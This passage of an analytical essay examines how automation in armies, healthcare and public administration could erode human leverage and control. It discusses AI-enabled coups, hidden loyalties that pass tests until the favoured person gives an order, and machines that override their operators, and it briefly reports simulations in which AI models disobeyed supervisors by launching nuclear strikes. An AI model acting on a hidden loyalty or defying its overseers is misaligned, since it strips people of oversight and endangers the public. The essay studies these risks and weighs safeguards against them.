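Some scholars think that the need for soldiers also helped ordinary people get the vote. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population takes part in war. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni proposed a reason why an elite would give conscripts the vote. A small elite that relies on conscripts needs them to fight hard, so it promises them a share of the country's wealth. But the conscripts have reason to doubt that it will keep this promise after the war. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it themselves.

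Several reforms fit this account. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" around 1900, when the country was introducing general conscription, and men won a broad franchise in 1909. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men at 21, and at 19 to those who had served in the war. It also barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

If armies helped to widen the franchise, the technology that determines their size may have affected voting rights too. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. Robots would continue this decline in the need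 for soldiers.

Political scientist Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) gives a different explanation. Using records of voting rights from around the world, he found that poorer men generally won the vote when elites feared unrest, while women more often gained it because parties expected to benefit from their support. New Zealand's women could vote in 1893, although they were not being conscripted. Prussia had universal conscription for men, but until 1918 it weighted their votes by the tax they paid. The Soviet Union fielded one of the largest armies in history without holding free elections.

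The decline of mass armies more directly tests whether people keep rights that military service may have helped them win. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. Both still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, as supporters of the military explanation can point out, but losing one source of influence was not enough to reverse the gains. The history therefore gives more support to the modest claim that mass armies helped some people get the vote than to the prediction that they would lose it without those armies.

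### How far machines have replaced soldiers

Flying drones have become a main weapon in several wars. In Sudan they caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures cited by Alabama Public Radio. The use of robots is most advanced in Ukraine, which CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls a laboratory for robot combat.

Most Ukrainian attack drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that the country could make four million drones a year. Ground robots are far less common. They mainly carry ammunition and food to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, which spares people some of the most dangerous journeys of the war. Some lay mines or carry machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots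 and drones, which soldiers operated from shelters.

Ukraine planned to supply its forces with about 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Zelensky said that January that those forces numbered 880,000 people. Even if every robot had arrived and survived, there would have been nearly 60 people for each one. Machines have taken over many tasks at the front, but the army still needs people to hold ground, and it now also needs people behind the front to repair the machines, charge batteries and study the video.

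Military drones have so far gained autonomy mostly in the last part of a flight. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones lock on to a target the pilot has already chosen and steer themselves for the final few hundred metres. Alabama Public Radio describes people as still in control for now, though very remotely. The Los Angeles Times reports activists' claims that armies in some conflicts have already used drones that can strike independently.

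How much a ruler needs soldiers' consent depends heavily on how many machines each person directs. A force of 10,000 remotely piloted drones with one pilot each needs 10,000 people who are willing to fire. If autonomy lets one person supervise a hundred drones, the same force needs only 100 people, and a ruler could choose each of them for loyalty. Remote operation may make refusal less likely even before that happens, because a pilot in another city would have seen the people in the road in Manila only on a screen, while the marines met them in person.

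The United States is reorganising its forces around such machines. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon plans to combine its drone efforts in a new command, which is expected to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November. This would put more of the machines under a single chain of command, making the rules that govern that chain more important, though it does not show that the weapons will choose their own targets.

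### Seizing power with automated forces

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. Past rulers and plotters needed many people to cooperate, which gave those people a chance to stop them. A group that could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation. The group might be military commanders, the leaders of an AI company, or a head of state with a few aides.

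*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three conditions that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. A leader might openly build AI systems loyal to him instead of to the law or the constitution. Someone might give systems a hidden loyalty that came to light only after others relied on them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats a takeover by people as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Making AI do exactly what its owner wants would reduce the danger from AI, but it would not stop an owner who wanted to seize power.

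Armies of machines would still depend on people to supply fuel, spare parts and computer chips, and those people could refuse. Mohseni's model partly supports this check on power, since it makes an AI's dependence on people matter more than its ability. But a refusal would do more to limit how long a usurper could rule than to prevent the seizure of power. A strike by chip-makers would take months to weaken an army that already had its chips, and a coup can be over in days. Foreign governments or rival forces with machines of their own might act sooner, though at the risk of a civil war.

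Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. They also want several people or bodies to share control of military systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that governments should spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. It warns that agreements to share power may be possible only before anyone has a decisive advantage.

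Divided command restores some of the need for consent. Suppose a law requires the president, a parliamentary committee and a court to approve any use of armed machines inside the country. Each has a 30% chance of approving an unlawful order, and they decide independently. Requiring all three approvals reduces the chance that such an order goes through from 30% to about 3%. However, it could also delay or block lawful orders in real emergencies. If each has a 95% chance of approving a lawful order in time, all three will do so only 86% of the time. Requiring any two approvals would let through 99% of lawful orders, but also 22% of unlawful ones. These figures assume independence, and the division would give little protection if one party had filled all three bodies with its supporters.

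### Machines that refuse orders

Building a robot to refuse to fire on protesters intentionally reduces the president's control over it. Whether this reduces human control more generally depends on who wrote the rule and who can change it. If an elected parliament has forbidden armed machines to act against peaceful crowds, a robot that refuses is carrying out parliament's decision, which parliament can repeal by its usual procedure. If the robot instead acts on its own view of what is good for the country, and nobody can overrule it, people have lost control even if it judges well, as they had with Asimov's Machines.

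Robots would also refuse unlawful orders differently from soldiers. Each soldier decides whether to obey, so a ruler has to win over or frighten many of them. Robots running the same program would all follow the same rule about unlawful orders, so if the program misjudged a case, every robot would make the same mistake. Anyone able to issue a software update could also remove the rule from all of them at once. Using several suppliers would help, as would requiring more than one body to approve an update.

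Too much refusal would also be dangerous. If a force wrongly refused even 1% of lawful orders, an enemy who learned what triggered the refusals could cause them deliberately. A machine that disobeys may also be more violent than its commanders intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which AI models disobeyed their supervisors by launching nuclear strikes.

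Citizens also cannot easily check what an army's machines would do. Fujimoto and Benz, who list gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI, contrast this with nuclear treaties. Inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned model or a permitted one that looked the same. Researchers have no comparable instrument for an AI system's loyalties. Tests can show that a system refuses an unlawful order in an exercise, but a system with a hidden loyalty might refuse such orders until one came from the person it served.

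Suppliers can also limit what military AI does, and American courts have had to consider whether this makes them a threat. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued the military could not rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" because of its views.

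The government had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

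The government had a real concern, because an elected government that could not use its weapons without a company's permission would have lost part of its own control. Even Lawfare, which found serious legal problems with the government's actions, accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about a supplier's reliability. The company might also be the small group that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. But a supplier's refusal is one of the few remaining checks on a government that no longer needs its soldiers to agree. A government that removes this check needs to replace it, for example with a parliament or court that can block unlawful uses and, unlike a company, answers to the public.

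One such safeguard would keep machines out of domestic policing altogether. Governments are pushed to automate their armies by the fear of falling behind an enemy, but no foreign enemy gains an advantage when a country uses human police and soldiers to control its own crowds. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home. A similar ban on armed machines would put a country at little disadvantage in wartime. People or technical locks would still have to enforce the ban, because a robot built for a foreign war can also be used in the capital.

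## Healthcare: depending on machines for care

Replacing health workers with machines mainly makes people more dependent on machines and leaves fewer people able to do the work if the machines stop. It does less to weaken people's leverage over a government, because nurses and doctors have far less of it than soldiers or taxpayers do. A strike may win them a pay rise and embarrass a minister, but they carry no weapons, and where the state pays for hospitals, their wages are an expense to it. A president who replaced every nurse with a machine would find it no easier to ignore an election. The argument from leverage applies more to patients, because a government that no longer needed healthy workers and recruits would have one less reason to treat them.

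### Dependence and control

A person depends on something if losing it would seriously harm her and she could not soon find a substitute. Someone with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin because she would die without it. Insulin also gives her much more control over her life, because it allows her to work, travel and plan for next year.

A woman who depends on insulin would lose control if somebody else could use that dependence to direct her. A sole supplier might sell only to customers who accepted its terms, or her insulin pump might start giving doses that she could neither check nor change. Competing manufacturers, a glucose meter and a few spare vials would protect her from these risks, although she would still need insulin as much as before.

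### Surgery

Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations in 2025 with the da Vinci, a robot whose instruments they move by hand from a console. Researchers have since had similar machines do parts of operations on their own, but in hospitals surgeons still control the operation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

The best-known experiment, from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, used gallbladders from dead pigs. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim, Chelsea Finn and colleagues report that a da Vinci surgical robot running their software completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each of eight test organs, with nobody at the controls, and recovered from its own mistakes. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team trained the software on about 17 hours of recordings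 of people operating the robot on 34 other pig organs, with each step and correction labelled. Every three seconds, one model takes the latest camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder or move the right arm to the right. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, and it paused for people to load clips and change tools. The 17 steps are only part of a gallbladder removal, and organs on a bench do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Eight successes are too few to establish that a robot is safe, because one that failed in a tenth of operations would still have a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

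Later experiments used living animals. In December 2025 a Chinese robot called Toumai clamped and cut a bile duct in a 30-kilogram pig. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* describes this as surgery without human assistance, but according to tech360.tv the robot did 88% of the steps on its own.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that removed the appendix from three of four rabbits, cutting with an electrical instrument. The team, based in Seoul, trained it on 849 demonstrations, recorded on four other live rabbits with sensors attached to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments. During the program's operations, the surgeon placed the instruments, told the program which phase the operation had reached and could take over at any moment. Software meant to recognise the phase from video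 agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing randomly among the four phases. In the fourth rabbit, a safety control stopped one arm before the program had moved it, and people finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

Robots of this kind still need to learn from surgeons. Practice on dead tissue gave the rabbit program almost no advantage once it had enough recordings from live operations, so Yee and colleagues concluded that someone has to make such recordings in the operating room.

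The surgeon Uday Devgan performed the first robotic cataract operations on people in October 2025. Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the ten operations and only supervised it for parts of the other five. Devgan is certain he will live to see a robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons by itself. He also expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, possibly from thousands of miles away. That surgeon would need to be able to take over, or at least talk somebody in the room through doing so.

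### Reading scans and renewing prescriptions

The strongest evidence that medical AI helps patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, and then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

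Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial aimed to show that AI screening was no worse than standard screening.

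The AI took over most of the second radiologist's work, but a person still decided which women to call back. The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it cannot show how well the AI would do alone, or how well the same radiologists would read scans without it after several years of using it.

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic decide whether to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. State and federal laws do not technically permit this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system cannot start a treatment or change a dose. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* reports that a doctor must approve its first 250 decisions in each category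 of drugs, after which doctors check only a sample.

In October the programme was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) gives the early results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it asked for more information, such as a laboratory test, and the doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. At these rates, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of the approvals. Without the review, all 65 would go straight to the pharmacy, though not all would be dangerous. The figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors taking part in the programme.

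A second company, Nolla Health, started offering first-time prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its app examines photographs of the patient's face, rates the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and writes a prescription that carries a clinician's name. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors supervise the AI less as it treats more patients. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescriptions and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month.

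A monthly sample is good at finding frequent errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them seriously wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and by the time a reviewer finds it, the patient may have used the cream for weeks. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be much harder to accept for heart drugs.

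### Staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Most robots in care homes do far less than this. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses 2017 data from 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The most common kind monitored residents' beds and alerted staff when somebody got up or fell. Others helped carers lift people, helped residents move about or kept them company.

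Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without, but this comparison could mislead, since a home might buy robots because it could not find staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of robots from regional differences in subsidies. Some of Japan's regional governments planned to subsidise many robots and others few or none, and the choice seems to have had little to do with local labour markets. By this estimate, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

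The whole increase was in workers on temporary, part-time or other flexible contracts. The number of care workers on these contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The estimates for regular employees were negative, but small enough that they could be due to chance. Since the survey counted people and not hours, a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have added staff. In an earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, and they thought this was consistent with lighter work.

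*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), which followed homes over time, supports the main finding. It found that employment and retention rose with robot adoption, and that carers moved towards tasks that need a human touch. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers.

Factory robots have cut jobs in some places and not in others, and Japanese care homes had unusual reasons to keep hiring. Care jobs had about twice as many openings per applicant as the average Japanese job, and officials expect a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. A sensor that monitors a bed at night also cannot wash the person in it, so the results are weak evidence about a future robot that could. In 2017, though, these homes were adding both machines and staff who could care for residents by hand, so they were not losing the ability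 to take the work back.

### Losing the skill

Doctors can keep their jobs and still lose some of their ability. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres started using it.

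Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. In a thousand unaided examinations, doctors would therefore miss adenomas in 16 to 105 more patients than before. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

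This was an observational study, so other changes at the four centres around the same time could explain part of the drop. It covered only six months, from September 2021 to March 2022. Such a quick decline may mean that doctors used to a prompt had become less attentive, and they might recover just as quickly. The study also included only experienced doctors, and Scimex notes that researchers still need to study less experienced ones. Omer Ahmad, a specialist at University College London who was not involved in the study, nevertheless called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

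Having doctors do some of their work unaided may not be enough to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors still did some examinations without AI after it was introduced, because their centres assigned its use at random, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, yet detection fell. Unaided practice may need to include feedback, for example by having a second doctor or the AI review the video afterwards and tell the first doctor what they missed.

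Patients as a whole could still gain. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 33% of patients with AI, a figure chosen for illustration, while their unaided rate falls from 28% to 22%. Average detection would then be higher than before AI if doctors used it in more than about 55% of examinations. A hospital that used it every day would find more adenomas than before on nearly every day, but fewer when the system failed.

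Whether a country could take the work back depends largely on how many skilled people remain to teach others. For example, a country might need 1,000 doctors who can examine a bowel unaided, where training takes two years and each skilled doctor can train two others at a time. If 500 remain, the country has enough after two years. If 50 remain, it has 150 after two years, 450 after four and 1,350 after six. If none remain, it has to bring in teachers from abroad or relearn the skill from textbooks and recordings, and nobody knows how long that would take.

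The delay matters more for some kinds of care than for others. A country could postpone routine bowel screening for several months and have some late diagnoses, but patients on ventilators cannot wait an hour. Intensive care could therefore pass the point of no return while it still had dozens of capable doctors, if they were too few to cover the wards as soon as the machines stopped.

### The master and the servant

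Hegel described this kind of dependence long before medical AI, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He imagined two people fighting because each wants the other to recognise him as free. One gives in from fear of death and becomes the other's servant. The master now enjoys what the servant produces and no longer deals with the material world himself. The servant gains skill by working on things and comes to see his own mind in what he has made. The master ends up needing the servant, and the recognition he fought for comes from somebody he does not regard as an equal.

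In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh applies this to automation. He argues that people remaining masters is a greater problem than the one usually warned of, that machines will enslave them. A master who has everything done for him becomes vulnerable, because he cannot manage alone, and loses the knowledge and experience that come from handling things directly. Coeckelbergh also questions whether "master" and "slave" are good words for people and their tools. He thinks they are most useful for drawing attention to power among human beings.

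To test the argument, suppose machines in a hospital diagnose, prescribe, operate and nurse, and no clinician can work without them. The board decides to cut the wait for hip replacements from six months to two. The machines reschedule the operating rooms and the wait falls. The board has got what it wanted, even though it depends on the machines completely.

Then the supplier sends an update that makes the program less willing to admit patients over 80 to intensive care. Even if no board member knows how to treat such patients, the board can discover this by having someone compare the hospital's death rates by age with those at other hospitals. It can reverse the change if its contract allows it to keep the old version or switch to another supplier. But if every hospital in the country runs the same program, the board can compare its death rates only with past ones and has no other program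 to switch to. It has then lost control of whom it treats, even though the machines are working perfectly. In a week-long power failure, by contrast, patients would die because nobody could look after them, whatever the board's rights.

Hospital boards have always included people who cannot perform surgery. They depend on surgeons but still control the hospital, because they can read complication rates, consult another surgeon and dismiss a bad one. As with the car company's board, lacking expertise does not by itself mean losing control. Human doctors are fairly easy to check and replace because they trained in different places and often disagree, whereas a second opinion from another copy of the same program would add very little.

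The comparison with Hegel's servant also fails because the company that supplies the program, rather than the program itself, gains the skill. The program need not want recognition, or anything else. The company owns the recordings and software and employs the engineers who understand them, so it gains power over the hospital that depends on them. This fits Coeckelbergh's point that talk of masters and slaves is most useful when it directs attention to other people.

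### Patients, doctors and the public

Several groups have some control over healthcare, and one can gain it while another loses it. For a patient, control means being able to understand a treatment, refuse it and choose something else. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Someone who could never afford the visit now has an option. But if clinics closed because most people used the app, a patient who distrusted it could refuse it only by going without treatment.

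In Utah, the medical profession has lost some of its control over who may practise and what counts as good practice. The state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, does not think AI tools can meet the standards he would require for them to practise alone. Doctors have a financial interest as well as a concern for patients, so their objections do not settle whether the software is safe. Their loss of control also does not mean that the public has lost control, since its elected legislature gave the state the power to waive the rules.

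Public control in Utah looks fairly strong so far. After the board's protest, the state kept the Doctronic programme but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board now oversees the reviews. Nolla's permission lasts a year and may be extended by two more. Two other companies with approved pilots need written permission before they reduce human supervision. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office also examined whether to make Doctronic's pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records.

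Nearly all of these safeguards rely on doctors who can tell a good prescription from a bad one. If reviewers spent years approving the software's choices and seldom made their own, their judgement might decline, as detection did in the Polish clinics, and they could keep signing prescriptions while missing most of the errors. The state could still end the waiver and require doctors to make the decisions again, but it would need enough doctors who were still able to make them.

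## Machines in distribution and administration: delegation or surrender

The program that renews prescriptions in Utah decides what one patient gets. Other programs help decide who receives a pension, whose tax return an inspector examines and which builder wins a road contract. Unlike welding or nursing, this work produces decisions that other people have to live with. A society could keep all its human welders and nurses and still lose control if machines decided who got what and which rules applied.

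### The argument from complexity

The best-known account of how people might hand over such decisions without meaning to comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

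Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than give up power voluntarily or have machines seize it. People let machines make one decision after another because the machines get better results, while society grows more complex. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, so he concludes that the machines are in effective control. If people do keep control, he expects a tiny elite to hold it.

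Joy discussed these ideas with Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but it does not counter Kaczynski's argument, in which the drift continues because people get used to each step.

The early steps of Kaczynski's argument are plausible. Swedish hospitals let software do most of a second radiologist's work because the results were at least as good. His claim that society must become too complex for people to follow is less certain, since machines could also simplify a tax code or explain it. The weakest step is the last, from depending on machines to being controlled by them. Kaczynski gives people only two choices: accept all of the machines' decisions or turn the machines off. But a hospital board can oversee surgeons without being able to operate. Similarly, a government that could not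 plan a national food supply by itself might still notice shortages, order larger reserves or give the work to a different system.

Someone defending Kaczynski could reply that shortages are easy to see, whereas many public decisions have slow or hidden results. If a machine sets pension contributions too low, the shortfall may not appear for thirty years, and a similar machine asked to check might miss the error too. Kaczynski's argument is therefore strongest for decisions whose effects appear late and which no independent system checks.

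A person who delegates decisions can still judge whether the results are good, overrule a particular decision and replace whoever is making them. Delegation becomes surrender when she can no longer do these things in practice, even if the law allows her to. Wiener's factory owner could still overrule his machine but could not judge when to do so. Conversely, a city may see that its traffic system favours the rich districts, but if its contract bars it from changing the settings or leaving for fifteen years, it has surrendered the decision for that time.

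### Why careful firms may lose to careless ones

People might see this coming and give up the three abilities anyway, because keeping them takes money and time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the commercial pressure in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods, all better than competitors whose staff work with AI. If people only slow such a company down, its owners and managers have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout the world economy, Ball writes, markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more.

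The pressure to drop human reviewers is strong when customers bear most of the cost of mistakes. Suppose a bank's lending software makes a serious mistake in 2% of applications. A human reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each review costs £5, so the bank spends £500 per 100 applications to prevent one mistake. If a mistake costs the customer £2,000 but the bank only £100, the bank saves £400 per 100 applications by dropping the reviewers. It can then lend more cheaply than a competitor that keeps them.

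If a law made banks pay for their customers' losses, review would be worth paying for again, because each £500 spent on it would prevent £2,000 of damage. Some places already impose this kind of liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave them wrong information about bereavement fares.

If the software improves until it makes a mistake in only 0.2% of applications, preventing one mistake costs £5,000, so even a bank that pays for all the harm it does will let the reviewers go. That is the right decision judged application by application, but the reviewers were also the people who could have taken the work back, and no single application justifies paying to keep that ability. Better software can therefore weaken human control even where the law makes firms pay for every error.

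Regulation can remove the disadvantage of being careful by imposing the same delay on everyone. When the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, American stock exchanges normally stop all trading for fifteen minutes, so traders lose nothing to faster competitors by waiting. Large errors can also make firms careful without any law. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it, which gave other traders a good reason to pay for checks. A firm with little competition also risks little by reviewing decisions slowly, though it risks just as little by ignoring complaints.

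These remedies are harder to apply between states, above all in war, because states compete without a common regulator. Most administration is under less pressure, since no foreign country gains much if a pension office spends another week on an appeal. Governments nevertheless cut human review to save money. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this could reinforce itself, because each time institutions bypass human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, fewer people remain who could contest the next decision.

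In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These dates are weak evidence because they come from a model of institutions that do not yet exist. The proposed remedy is more useful. Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even when machines decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. The bank in the example would in effect have to keep a few reviewers even though they lose it money.

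### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office reported earnings by the year. From 2016 a program divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings people had declared. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly declare no earnings while on benefits. The program would count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight of the year and calculate that she owed money.

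Before the scheme, staff usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by asking the employer. Under the scheme, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Ministers and senior officials decided to run the scheme this way, mainly to save money. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind would be unlawful without new legislation. People could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department accepted the result in that case without appealing, and carried on as before. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so hardly anyone else who had received a letter could learn of the ruling.

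The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato, a local government employee, had brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

It took more than three years to stop an error that anyone could demonstrate with simple arithmetic. Ministers had not surrendered control to the program. They could have assessed, overruled or replaced it at any time, but had no reason to while the money came in. The people who received the letters did lose control, and they regained it through payslips, free lawyers and a court ruling that the government could not confine to one case.

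### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by risk, and an official examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the official received no information about why an application had scored highly. The official therefore had little basis for judging the scores.

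Rules written by people caused most of the damage. When officials found even a small fault, such as a missing signature, they often demanded that the parents repay a whole year's benefit or more. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. They could appeal, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

Correction came mainly from outside the courts. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly demanded documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept publishing what they found. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and stayed in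 office. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and was still working through their claims in 2025.

This case is more worrying than Robodebt for anyone who relies on appeals, because parents could appeal but kept losing for years. But it is more encouraging about politics, because an opposition and a free press eventually corrected both the officials and the judges. The MPs and reporters didn't need to understand the risk model, because they could compare what the tax authority said about particular families with those families' bank statements.

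Both scandals happened even though the states still depended on their citizens' work and taxes. The victims were relatively few, and many were poor. Budgets and public anger about welfare fraud, not competition, pushed both governments to automate. People can use machines to govern other people badly even in a society where no machine has any power of its own.

### Governments and AI in 2025 and 2026

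Newer systems can read documents and give written reasons, so governments can use them for decisions that require more than arithmetic. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over awarding public contracts, to free them of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents online. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human was still legally accountable for it. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

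A company that lost a tender could still complain to Albania's procurement commission, whose members are people. But the government gave few details of how Diella would compare bids or who would supervise it, which would make a bad award hard to detect. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the two most senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court put them under house arrest. The accusation did not concern Diella's own decisions, but it shows that if software evaluated the bids, corruption could move from the clerks who used to compare them to the people who set the criteria and run the system.

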